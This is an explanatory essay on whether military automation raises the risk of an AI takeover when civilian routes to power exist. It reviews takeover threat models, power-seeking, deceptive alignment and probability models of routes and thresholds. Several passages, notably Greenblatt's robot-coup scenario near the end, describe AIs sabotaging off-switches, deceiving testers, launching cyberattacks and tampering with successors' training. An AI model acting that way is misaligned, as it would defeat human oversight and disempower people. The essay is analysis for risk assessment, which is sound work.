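# Does military automation matter for AI takeover if civilian routes to power exist?

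## What a takeover is and why armed force enters the question

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power over humanity that humans cannot take back. It might be violent or nonviolent, take a week or decades, and involve one system or millions. Most researchers who take the possibility seriously are concerned with misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Armed forces are relevant because an AI that controlled them would already have much of what it needs for a takeover, and because a government that caught an AI seizing power by other means might well call on them to stop it. Militaries have begun to use AI, and writers on AI risk disagree about how much this affects the risk of a takeover.

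### Takeover and misalignment

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and use it. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build a decent daily life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. These losses need not occur together. People might, for example, live comfortably in a world whose direction they no longer affect.

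Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* covers the violent end of the range, in which AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reviews a newer class of scenarios at the other end, in which human control gradually erodes across the economy, politics, culture and the military without any sudden seizure. Such a gradual loss counts as a takeover if AI systems end up with the power and humans cannot recover it. If the world has merely become too complicated for anybody to steer, nobody has taken over, and Bales sets that case aside. He also sets aside the case in which a few people use AI to seize power for themselves, the subject of Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*.

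A misaligned AI system competently does something its makers did not want, like an employee who steals from the company. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the contrasting example of a trading system that loses money because it misjudged a share price. That system is faulty rather than misaligned, because it did its intended job badly. Harm from misalignment may still be local. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. People might die, but the system would not threaten human control of the world unless it also did something like break into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or resist the engineers who come to remove it.

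A system could acquire goals like these through its training, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022). People rate the system's behaviour, and training pushes it towards whatever earns high ratings, but people can only rate what they see. In one experiment, a system that should have learned to grab a ball with a claw learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, and people rated this as a grasp. Ngo and his co-authors expect that a more capable system could also work out when its supervisors are watching, behave well throughout training to reach deployment with its goals intact, and then stop behaving well. They call this deceptive alignment. If they are right, a defence ministry could test a misaligned system at length and find nothing wrong with it.

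### Integration and automation

Hard power is the ability to compel or destroy by physical force, or to withstand it. An armoured brigade has hard power, and so does a missile silo buried deep enough to survive an attack. Armed forces can bring AI close to hard power in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Military integration gives AI models a role in military work, such as analysis, planning, targeting or command, while humans stay in their posts. Typically, a staff officer has a language model summarize forty field reports in one page before the morning briefing. According to Programmable Mutter's *AI is a bureaucratic technology*, the appeal is that systems such as Claude, Anthropic's language model, can bring together scattered information and so may improve coordination in the Pentagon, which depends on many separate decisions fitting together.

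Military automation replaces soldiers, operators and commanders with AI-run systems, so that a person or an AI can use force without the cooperation of other humans. For example, a base might replace its night sentries with armed robots that watch the fence, decide who is an intruder and open fire. Parts of this already exist. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, define lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that can identify, target and kill without human intervention, and they think fully autonomous drones were probably first used in battle in Libya in March 2020.

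The practical difference is whether anyone is left who can refuse. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning bunker, saw his equipment report incoming American missiles, judged the alarm false and ignored it. An officer who reads AI-written summaries may be misled by them but can still refuse, whereas a chain of command with no people in it has nobody who can. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons could leave any room for such disobedience.

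Integrating AI into a military can lead to automation that nobody planned. Hendrycks and his co-authors give a fictional example in which officers ask AI systems for advice, notice that it is better than their own judgement, and give it more weight. A new weapon then cuts the warning time before an attack, and commanders who do not trust their rivals to hold back reluctantly let the AI systems retaliate on their own. The example ends in an accidental war, with no AI seizing power, but a sensible officer might make each of these decisions.

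Integration can also do harm while it lasts. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) lists what a misaligned system could gain from a military post: sensitive information, which would improve its understanding of the world; authority to issue commands; and freedom to act without approval, which would make signs of misalignment easier to miss. Rules that keep a human in the loop might preserve the power to override the system.

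### Why an AI might seek power

Carlsmith's report is still the usual starting point for this question. He confines his argument to AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy or persuasion; make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power would do for them.

1. Power, in Carlsmith's sense, is whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Money and computers are examples, and so is not being switched off.

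2. A system that plans well towards almost any large objective will therefore find that having more power improves its plans.

3. If its objectives are ones that its developers would reject, they will try to correct it, and plans that include escaping correction will score better still.

This does not require hatred of humans, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, an idea the literature calls instrumental convergence. It has some experimental support. When OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, the agents learned to seize and lock blocks and ramps, although the scoring did not reward them for touching these objects. Ngo and his co-authors also cite a mathematical result by Turner and colleagues, which defines a state's power as its average value across a wide range of reward functions (the rules that score an agent's outcomes).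 Turner and colleagues prove that, in a wide class of environments, the best policy for a randomly chosen reward function tends to move towards states with high power. The theorem concerns optimal policies and random goals, which real systems do not have, though later work extends it to some non-optimal policies.

Most people do not spend their lives seeking power, and critics ask why a machine would. Carlsmith replies that people hold back largely because seeking power takes great effort and brings poor returns. Few people will try to found a billion-dollar company, though most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. He takes more seriously the objection that training might produce systems that never consider plans involving illicit power, just as most people never consider murder. He thinks this would be very good news, but it would require a system that understands how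 power would help it and still consistently leaves such plans out of consideration. Bales is more doubtful than Carlsmith and guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He thinks much depends on whether AI systems come to have broad goals, covering long periods and large scales, or narrow ones, such as giving advice on a single trade within the next minute.

Carlsmith goes on to list what a power-seeking system could use. The main resources are these:

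- Compute, meaning the hardware and time to run programs. More of it would let an AI run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new systems. It could hack, rent or buy compute; manufacturing it is slow and takes factories that cost billions of dollars.

- Money, which it might steal, invest or earn by selling goods and services.

- Human labour, which it might obtain by payment, promises, persuasion, threats or blackmail.

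- Social influence, including lobbying, manipulation of political argument, and support for particular candidates, companies, dictators or terrorists.

- Automated infrastructure: factories, laboratories, vehicles, electrical grids, drones and weapons systems.

- Destructive capacity, from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to armed robots, mass surveillance and attacks on food, water or energy supplies.

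Weapons appear here under both destructive capacity and automated infrastructure. As destructive capacity, they are a means of killing or threatening people, however the AI gets them. They count as automated infrastructure when they work without a human operator, and Carlsmith expects such machines to be much easier for an AI to control than anything that depends on human workers. That expectation is a large part of the case for worrying about military automation. The other side can also cite him, because he adds that an AI's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services.

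He also separates seeking power from getting it. Humans may notice and correct the attempt, and they will probably have AI tools to help them. In 2021 he put the overall chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 per cent. He had already called that figure highly unstable when he raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

### Two threat models and the zero-sum remark

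Ngo and his co-authors sketch the possible routes as two "threat models". In "assisted decision-making", people come to rely on AI assistants, which feed them biased information, manipulate their emotions and take over more and more of their decisions, until the assistants are in effect running large companies or other influential organisations. As an early sign, the paper cites the romantic attachment many users felt to Replika, a companion chatbot. In "weapons development", AI systems design weapons more powerful than any under human control, gain access to manufacturing facilities through hacking or persuasion, and use the weapons to extort or attack. The early sign here is a 2022 experiment in which researchers rewarded a drug-discovery AI system for toxicity. Hendrycks and his co-authors report that it proposed 40,000 candidate chemical agents within six hours. The system only proposed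 molecules, and in the sketch AI systems would still have to hack or persuade their way to manufacturing the weapons.

Neither sketch begins with an AI that already commands an army. Assisted decision-making could involve military commanders as well as company executives, and military integration would fit there. Weapons development bypasses existing forces. Anyone who thinks military automation is decisive has to explain what it adds to these two routes.

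A passing remark in the same paper may be part of the answer. The paper predicts that misaligned AI systems will gain power at humanity's expense, partly because many types of power, "such as military power", are zero-sum, so that one side's gain is another side's loss. If two hostile countries with a hundred tanks each both buy a hundred more, neither is better placed to defeat the other, because what matters is their relative strength. An AI that becomes militarily superior to humanity therefore leaves humanity militarily inferior, whatever its intentions. Wealth is not zero-sum in this way, since an AI that earns money by selling a useful medicine may leave its customers better off.

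Bales shows that the argument that nearly every goal rewards power does not by itself establish that an AI would have any reason to want superiority over humans. He distinguishes power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise would not, from power-to, the ability to do things. Domination, which is illegitimate power-over, always disempowers somebody, but one party can gain power-to without disempowering anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth while the patients gain health. The argument concerns only power-to, so an AI would need some further reason to seek power over humans. Bales suggests that it might want their labour, or might want to stop them from shutting it down or building a rival. Ngo and his co-authors also give the second reason.

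Both reasons apply only to AIs within a certain range of ability. A weak AI could not gain power over humans, and an overwhelmingly strong one would have little use for their labour and face little threat from them. Even within that range, force may be a poor choice. It invites retaliation from humans, who could use any AI systems they still control, and trade might secure the same labour and reduce the same threat at a lower risk.

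### The dispute

Some writers hold that handing weapons and command to AI systems would make a takeover much easier, since it would remove the people whom a misaligned AI would otherwise have to persuade, deceive or defeat. Others hold that it hardly matters, because an AI able to exploit such a position could also gain power through civilian robots, biological weapons, money or persuasion. Forum posts from 2024 and 2026 set out these two positions, and RAND has also warned that highly capable AI combined with mobile, dexterous robots could create a systemic vulnerability. The disagreement is partly about how strong an AI one has in mind. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that the classic arguments rely on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many different paths. On that assumption, one more path adds little, but an automated army might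 be the path that works for an AI with only a few poor options.

1. Does military automation add to the risk of takeover, given everything else an AI could do? An AI with an army is an alarming thing, but if the same AI would have won without the army, the army added nothing to the risk.

2. Do civilian routes need force in the end? An AI that has made a fortune keeps it only as long as banks, courts and police allow, and people who discover what it is doing can cut the power to its data centres or bomb them. If every civilian route runs into resistance of that kind, the state of the world's armed forces bears on all of them.

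3. In what order would an AI go after its targets? Militaries might come first because they have the weapons, or last because they are well guarded and quick to respond.

No takeover has occurred, so nobody can answer these questions from past cases. Arguments like Carlsmith's are only as good as their premises. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence for misaligned power-seeking in 2023 and concluded, in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction. Scenarios like the story of the automated war show that one step could lead to another, but not how likely that is. Analogies are also common, and one of the oldest is that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but notes that chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and never controlled the fate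 of mice.

Finally, some evidence comes from tests of single capabilities. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to none in a simulator. This is good evidence about simulated dogfights, but little evidence about whether an AI could capture an air force, keep it fuelled and defend it against everyone trying to retake it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws the same distinction for catastrophic risks generally, between evidence that a harmful mechanism exists and evidence that it could reach a permanent end state.

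## Four things "matters" can mean

Someone who holds that military automation matters for takeover could be making any of four claims:

1. Military automation is necessary. No AI could take over without it.

2. It is sufficient. A misaligned AI that ran automated armed forces could take over whatever else it lacked.

3. It lowers the capability threshold, the lowest level of AI ability at which a takeover is likely to succeed. A less able AI could then do what only a more able one could do before.

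4. It raises the chance of success for an AI whose ability stays the same.

Sceptics reply that other routes exist, since an AI might take over using a pathogen or a fortune. That refutes the claim that military automation is necessary, but not the other three claims. The other routes may be risky, and military automation could both improve an AI's odds and allow a less capable AI to succeed where it would otherwise have failed.

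Military automation also isn't sufficient for takeover, but for a different reason. In Scientific American, a member of a RAND team lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humankind: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without humans to support it. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. An AI in charge of missile launches would have the physical systems but might lack the other three. Takeover is a less demanding goal than extinction, so it might require less, but the AI would still have to keep its forces supplied and repaired. The list also counts against military automation being necessary, because its examples of what an AI might control include chemical plants as well as nuclear launch systems.

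The claims about threshold and odds are harder to dismiss, and both can be shown on a graph of the chance of a successful takeover against AI ability. If military automation raises the curve, the vertical gap between the old and new curves is the gain in odds at a given ability. The horizontal gap, measured at whatever chance counts as "likely", is the fall in the threshold. One can change without the other. For example, if automation raised a weak AI's chance from 1 to 20 per cent (invented numbers) and made no difference to stronger AIs, the weak AI would be twenty times as likely to succeed, but a threshold set at 50 per cent would stay where it was.

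### When an army is a substitute

In the simplest case, civilian routes and an automated army are substitutes, so an AI could take over through either one. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, uses this structure to argue that AI is more dangerous than any single scenario suggests, because several could happen and any one of them would be bad enough. The same structure also supports the sceptic who thinks military automation matters little, because each additional route adds less to the chance of takeover when the others already work well.

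Let *c* be the chance that the AI would succeed through civilian routes and *m* the chance that it would succeed through the military route, and suppose that the two are independent. The AI fails only if both fail, which has probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *m*), so its overall chance of success is *c* + *m*(1 − *c*). Without the military route, its chance would be *c*, so military automation adds *m*(1 − *c*).

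If *m* is 0.3 (an invented value) and the civilian routes have a 0.95 chance of success, automation adds 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, raising the total chance from 0.95 to 0.965. If the civilian routes have only a 0.10 chance, automation adds 0.27, raising the total from 0.10 to 0.37. Two people could therefore agree about what an AI could do with an army and still disagree about whether military automation matters, because one of them thinks the AI would probably win without it.

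Even in the first case, the added risk may be worth caring about, because humanity's chance of escaping a takeover falls from 5 to 3.5 per cent, a loss of almost a third. In this model, automation always removes a fraction *m* of the remaining chance of escape, however small that chance is.

Assuming that the routes are independent favours the view that military automation matters. Suppose instead that every route depends on the same skill, such as deceiving overseers, so that an AI good enough for the harder route is always good enough for the easier one. Its overall chance of taking over is then the larger of *c* and *m*, and automation adds only max(0, *m* − *c*). If *m* is 0.3, automation adds 0.20 when *c* is 0.10 and nothing when *c* is 0.95. The same formula applies if people would shut the AI down after one failed attempt, because it would then have to pick the route with the best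 odds.

The truth probably lies between these cases. Sotala points out that an AI does not need to be superhuman at everything to be dangerous, and the abilities he focuses on (social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare) are quite different. An AI that was poor at biology and good at tactics would gain a lot from an army. But almost every route requires the AI to hide its intentions for a while, so an AI that is bad at this will tend to fail at all of those routes.

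The military route might also work in just those situations where the civilian routes fail. Automation then adds as much as it can, which is the smaller of *m* and 1 − *c*. With *c* at 0.95, that is at most 0.05. So if the sceptic is right that civilian routes are nearly certain to succeed, the relation between the routes hardly affects the conclusion, and the part of the argument most open to doubt is the 0.95 estimate itself.

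### When an army is a complement

Most civilian routes look less certain if humans can respond. Suppose a takeover has two stages. The AI first needs an opening, such as a large fortune or control of some factories, and then has to survive people cutting its power, destroying its data centres or sending troops. An army would complement the opening by making it more useful. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls models like this "conjunctive", because a disaster requires several conditions together and so can be no more probable than any one of them.

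Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an opening is 0.5 and the chance of surviving countermeasures is 0.2. The chance of takeover is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Now suppose that machines have replaced most soldiers, and that the AI can turn some of them to its side or at least stop them from moving against it. If this raises its chance of survival to 0.6, the chance of takeover triples to 0.30, even though automation has given the AI no new way to begin.

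In this case, better civilian routes make military automation matter more. The gain from automation is the chance of an opening multiplied by the improvement in survival, so it grows as better civilian routes make an opening more likely. When the two are substitutes, the gain shrinks as civilian routes improve. The table compares the two cases, using the same invented figures as above.

| Chance that the civilian part succeeds | Gain from an army as a substitute (*m* = 0.3) | Gain from an army as a complement (survival rises from 0.2 to 0.6) |
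|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

The left-hand column means something different in each calculation. For a substitute, the civilian part is an entire takeover, including whatever the AI must do to keep its power. For a complement, it is only the opening. Suppose a very capable AI has a 0.95 chance of making a fortune or releasing a pathogen, but then only a 0.2 chance of surviving the response. Then *c* is 0.19, though it is easy to count only the opening and put it at 0.95. An army that offered a separate route would add about 0.24 rather than 0.015, and an army that protected the opening would add 0.38.

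Automation does not necessarily help the AI. If the machines stayed under human control and responded faster than soldiers, they might cut the AI's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.1, and the total would fall from 0.10 to 0.05. The worry about military automation therefore depends partly on who would actually control the machines in a crisis.

### The cheapest route sets the threshold

Security engineers have a similar problem, because an attacker needs only one way in. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) draws the attacker's goal as the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it as branches. A thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the door, or arranging for somebody to install the safe badly. When the branches are alternatives, reaching the goal costs only as much as the cheapest one. If the thief must complete several steps together, such as getting the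 owner to say the combination aloud and listening in, the total cost is the sum of the steps.

The rule for alternatives is the same for ability as for money. The overall threshold for takeover is the lowest threshold of any route. But the rule for steps is different. If a single scale of ability is a fair simplification, an AI that can do the hardest step can also do the easier ones, so a route's threshold is that of its hardest step.

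Suppose that three civilian routes require abilities of 70, 75 and 80 on some invented scale. The threshold is 70. If an automated army offers a route that requires 60, the threshold falls to 60. If the military route requires 72, the threshold stays at 70, even though the military route is easier than two of the three civilian ones. An army could also lower the threshold as a complement to a civilian route. Suppose the route at 70 requires an ability of 40 for the opening and 70 for surviving countermeasures. If automation made survival possible at 50, the route would require only 50. Making only the opening easier would not lower the threshold, because surviving countermeasures would still require 70.

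A lower threshold can mean less time to prepare. If the best AI systems gain ten points a year, a fall in the threshold from 70 to 60 makes takeover possible a year earlier. The lost year is the last of the preparation period, when the AI systems available to help would have been most useful. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith argues that agents too weak to take over easily could be extremely valuable for alignment research, cybersecurity and methods of controlling later systems.

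Schneier gives two examples that a sceptic could use. In the first, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. The owner then pays this person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000, but the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten the person instead. The second example concerns PGP, an e-mail encryption program. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, although recording what somebody types is far easier than breaking the encryption at any of the usual lengths. Similarly, keeping AI out of the armed forces might push an AI on to the next easiest route, or might block a route that it would never have chosen.

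The PGP example is limited, however, because its users were strengthening a barrier that was already the strongest part of the system, while a military that replaces its soldiers removes a barrier. Whether that removal matters depends on whether the new route is easier than the easiest old one. For example, a person who tapes a passphrase to the monitor makes their e-mail much less secure even if keystroke recorders exist.

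Thresholds also depend on the world around the AI. Sotala notes that the better the world is at biological defence, the better an AI must be at biological attack to pose a major risk. Authority can also make up for ability. A human in control of a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, and an AI with the same authority might need to be no more intelligent. But being able to start a war doesn't mean being able to win it, and Sotala has separate terms for the two levels of danger. A "major strategic advantage" is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. A "decisive strategic advantage", a term he takes from Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. Military automation might give a mediocre AI a major strategic advantage but leave it far from a decisive one.

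### Whether an AI would try

All these calculations assume that the AI makes an attempt. Writers who have very powerful systems in mind can reasonably assume this. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) relays the argument that, for a sufficiently superior artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's), disempowering humanity would bring great benefits with little downside, because it should be easy. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) builds the assumption into its mathematical model, in which an agent that confronts humans always wins and incurs a one-time cost, *C*. In such a model, an automated army could reduce *C* but could not raise the agent's chance of winning, because victory is already certain.

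Carlsmith's framework drops this assumption. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* compares an AI's favourite takeover plan with its "best benign alternative", the best thing it could do instead. The comparison depends on how much the AI values that alternative, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to the steps required, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad it would find failure. If the AI could easily take over in many ways, it doesn't need to consider failure and can probably find a way it does not object to. Otherwise, it has to weigh all five factors. An AI that wanted only to make a single paperclip might see some use in ruling the world, since it could then check and recheck the paperclip, but even a 1 per cent risk of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make the plan much less attractive.

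In a simple version of the comparison, an AI values success at *S*, failure at *F* and the benign alternative at *B*. Leaving aside objections to the means, an AI that maximises expected value attempts takeover when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than (*B* − *F*)/(*S* − *F*). Suppose, again with invented values, that *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and military automation raises *p* from 0.10 to 0.30, as in the example of complements.

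- If *B* is 40, the AI needs odds better than 0.40. It cooperates with or without the army, and the risk from a deliberate attempt stays at zero.

- If *B* is 20, it needs odds better than 0.20. It would have cooperated before and now makes an attempt, so the risk goes from zero to 0.30.

- If *B* is 5, it would have tried at 0.10 anyway. The risk goes from 0.10 to 0.30, just as in the calculation that took the attempt for granted.

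An improvement in the odds of a takeover can therefore matter more than its size suggests, but only if the AI's alternative to takeover is moderately attractive. Readers of Carlsmith's post disagreed about how attractive it would be. One commenter thought that lawful trade would usually serve an AI better than a violent takeover, for much the same reasons as Bales gives, and added that other AIs would have their own reasons to resist. Another expected the alternative to be worth almost nothing to a misaligned AI, because its values would barely overlap with human ones. If the second commenter is right, such an AI would attempt a takeover even at slim odds, and an army would affect its chance of success more than its decision to try.

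Competition could push an AI the same way. Sotala describes two AIs that could each become dominant given enough time to prepare. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its chances are highest, even if they are still low. A rival therefore reduces *B*, so a modest increase in *p* may be enough to prompt an attempt.

Taking power by force may also destroy some of what the AI hopes to gain. Carlsmith observes that someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom might not want it if the only way to take it was to turn it into a nuclear wasteland. Control of a nuclear arsenal could thus raise *p* while lowering *S*. If *S* falls from 100 to 50 and *B* is 20, *p* must exceed 0.40 for the AI to attempt a takeover, so raising *p* to 0.30 is no longer enough. Robot troops that could occupy cities and factories without wrecking them would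 be more dangerous in this respect.

An AI's aversion to certain methods is also more likely to prevent a takeover when it has few routes to power. An AI that could take over only by lying to people or hacking data centres might refuse because training had given it a strong aversion to both. Each additional route gives it another chance to find one that its aversions do not rule out. A weapon with a firm aversion to harming people would be useless, so developers of military systems would have to settle for a weaker aversion.

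In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI wants, from "option control", which shapes what it is able to do. Societies use both against crime. They teach children that stealing is wrong, and they make theft difficult and unlikely to pay. Giving weapons to AI systems gives up some option control, so safety depends more on motivation control. This may be tolerable when developers can verify what a system wants, but otherwise it is a serious loss, even if the system would never have come close to taking over without the weapons.

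### How complete a takeover has to be

The answer also depends on what counts as takeover. Someone who counts any permanent loss of human influence might put the chance of a successful civilian route at 0.8, while someone who counts only forcible subjection might put it at 0.1. If *m* is 0.3 and the routes are independent, military automation adds 0.06 to the first person's probability of takeover and 0.27 to the second's. They could therefore disagree about whether military automation matters even if they expect the same future.

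Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. An AI that powerful might have little use for an existing army. For less extreme outcomes, how much armed force contributes depends on the kind of loss.

Domination is illegitimate power over people. It can exist before anybody exercises it, as it does when a dictator happens to leave his subjects alone. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly have such power if they were capable and numerous enough, and if people handed them crucial military and economic systems that they then used to gain wealth, technology and political power. They could have it without ever giving an order. If takeover means domination, running the armed forces is already a large part of it, so it makes little sense to ask how much closer that brings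 the AI to takeover.

Incapacitation, the loss of the means to build a decent life, can happen without an AI controlling anyone. An AI with large enough goals might use up the land, energy and materials that people depend on. It would need force to the extent that people fought to keep them. An army is therefore a complement here, because the more the AI takes, the more resistance it has to overcome.

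Disenfranchisement, the loss of influence over the direction of civilisation, could happen without any military involvement. Bales imagines AI systems spreading through the Milky Way while humans keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, but have no say in what happens beyond the Earth. One reason the AI systems might leave the Earth alone is that humans have highly destructive weapons and could retaliate after a first strike. That reason would disappear if a misaligned AI ran those weapons. Military automation could therefore lead to humans losing the Earth as well, even if it played no part in their losing influence over the rest of the galaxy.

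## The argument that military automation makes takeover easier

Armies are hard to build and hard to steal. The main argument for worrying about military automation is that states may spare a misaligned AI both tasks:

1. Getting hard power is normally the most difficult part of a takeover.

2. Armed forces depend on soldiers and operators, who can refuse to take part.

3. Military automation removes those people.

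4. States have their own reasons to automate, so the AI does not have to build the army itself.

5. A misaligned AI could therefore take over with less ability than it would need to create an army or win over a human one.

In an August 2026 LessWrong post, Khursheed and Turner argue that military procurement is giving AI systems what they had to seize in older takeover scenarios. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was more measured in a 2024 answer, saying that large robot armies "moderately" raise his estimate of the chance of doom.

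### Getting hold of an army

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the researcher Carl Shulman considers how an AI could get hard power. An AI that has secretly taken over the servers it runs on may have enormous intellectual resources, but people can still destroy the servers. It could steal cryptocurrency, as the North Korean government does, and use the money to hire people, but Shulman does not think that tens of billions of stolen dollars would buy a military on the scale of a nation's. Forethought points out in its study of AI-enabled coups that a large force would also be hard to build in secret, because building one today takes many people a long time, and the authorities would shut down a private army well before it could challenge them.

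Some sceptics accept this premise and find it reassuring. *Why misaligned AGI won't lead to mass killings* argues that an AI will never have more tanks, guns or poisons than Russia, China or the United States. Its author's one real concern is an AI that takes complete control of an existing country's military, and the author thinks even that would amount to one more totalitarian government. Military automation would make it easier for an AI to take such control.

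The premise fails for a sufficiently capable AI. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt describes how very superhuman AIs could invent something like nanotechnology and very quickly gain their own military power. The argument applies instead to AIs closer to human level, which might be fast, numerous and well coordinated but could not invent an arsenal from scratch.

### People who can refuse

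Even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. It says military coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. People can also stop to question an alarm, as Petrov did. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2026) gives a second case, from 1995, when Russian leaders had to judge whether a Norwegian rocket launch was a real threat.

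This check often fails. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and each time enough armed people presumably obeyed the plotters or stood aside. Plotters can also deceive soldiers instead of persuading them. In one of Forethought's fictional examples, officers hack the AI system that advises most of the military and have it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is virtually complete. Soldiers are free to resist but see no point. A misaligned AI could use the same trick without any robots, so human soldiers make takeover harder but not impossible.

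The check may also weaken while the people are still in their posts. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?* (2026), an article about American military AI, relays a warning from RAND researchers that operators may defer to AI recommendations even when there are signs of a mistake. Over time, operators can come to confirm recommendations without judging them. An operator with this habit might well approve a wrong target, but he would be less likely to approve an attack on his own parliament. An AI taking over by force would probably need people to accept some orders as strange as that.

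Machines could in principle refuse orders too. Forethought recommends training military AI to obey the law and reject orders that would further a coup, although today's systems follow instructions and leave legality to their operators. Such training would help against a treacherous general but would do little against a misaligned AI, because the danger there is that the machines disobey. A robot that can overrule a general it believes is staging a coup can also overrule one who is trying to stop the robots. Designers therefore face a tradeoff between protection from human plotters and protection from the machines.

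### Why states might automate anyway

No major power wants to lose its government to an AI, so the fourth premise needs some explanation. In the Patel interview, Shulman explains it by distrust between countries. If AI greatly multiplied one country's industrial and military capacity, a rival that had not done the same would be helpless. A country with a lead of a year or two could wait, since it would still have time to build robot armies later. As others caught up, waiting would become more dangerous, and its leaders might accept the risk of their own robot army to avoid defeat by a foreign one. Governments could avoid this by giving each other credible assurances, but that is hard when they distrust each other.

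Militaries have good reason to be cautious, because a weapon that turns on its owner is worse than no weapon. Forethought expects competition to make them less cautious, partly because officials could easily dismiss the risk of a coup as theoretical. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Losing the Loop* that the US Department of War is rapidly expanding its use of AI, and The Record reports in *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves towards autonomous warfare* that the department relies on commercial suppliers whose priorities do not always match its own. This behaviour supports Forethought's political forecast only weakly, because a department can use a great deal of AI without replacing its soldiers.

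Khursheed and Turner add that warning signs may stay classified. People who work on AI governance often discuss "warning shots", which *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes as events that could persuade the unconvinced, often by causing limited harm. Greenblatt similarly hopes that developers will catch AIs in a few early attempts at something bad, study what happened and use it to show others the danger. If a warehouse robot ignored its stop command and injured somebody, reporters and outside researchers would have a fair chance of hearing about it. But if a combat drone did the same in a secret exercise, its military would know and would want to fix it, while legislators, rival militaries and the researchers best able to recognise the pattern might never find out.

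### Greenblatt's robot coup

In a robot coup, AI systems that already operate large robot forces suddenly seize power. In the version Greenblatt outlined to 80,000 Hours, the United States and China each build a vast autonomous robot army, with AIs doing much of the building. Each country is pleased with its army because the other has one. The people in charge may believe they can switch the robots off, but the AIs have sabotaged the mechanism or found a way around it.

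The robots then move all at once. They already control the military and can coordinate far more closely than human troops. Meanwhile, the AIs might launch cyberattacks to disrupt the human response. They might also use biological weapons, though Greenblatt thinks these may not be necessary. The AIs might not need to kill people if resistance had become pointless.

Greenblatt says that none of this requires very superhuman capabilities. The AIs in his story need less ability because they do not have to invent a new class of weapon. Governments have already bought the weapons and deployed them. The AIs still have to deceive the people who test them, defeat the off-switch and act together at the right moment, all of which are difficult.

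He also thinks the AIs could act while people still believed the robot army was weaker than the human one. In an invented example, a country has 100 brigades, of which 30 are robotic. The AIs turn 20 of the robot brigades and the other 10 stay loyal, so the government has 80 brigades against 20. But if 65 of the 80 depend on computer networks for orders, fuel and transport, and a cyberattack immobilises them for a week, the government has only 15 that can fight that week. If the attack immobilises only 30, the government has 50. The outcome depends as much on how well the human forces can work without their networks as on how many robots there are.

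Waiting for an army is also risky for the AI. Greenblatt writes that AIs might act early because they fear other AIs, expect humans to get better at controlling them, or are impatient. A model that expects a successor with different goals to replace it in a year has little to gain from an army that will be ready in five years. It could try to tamper with its successors' training so that they share its goals, which Greenblatt considers possible once AIs do most of the work at an AI company. But the robot coup would then require a second successful deception, which has to last through several generations of models.

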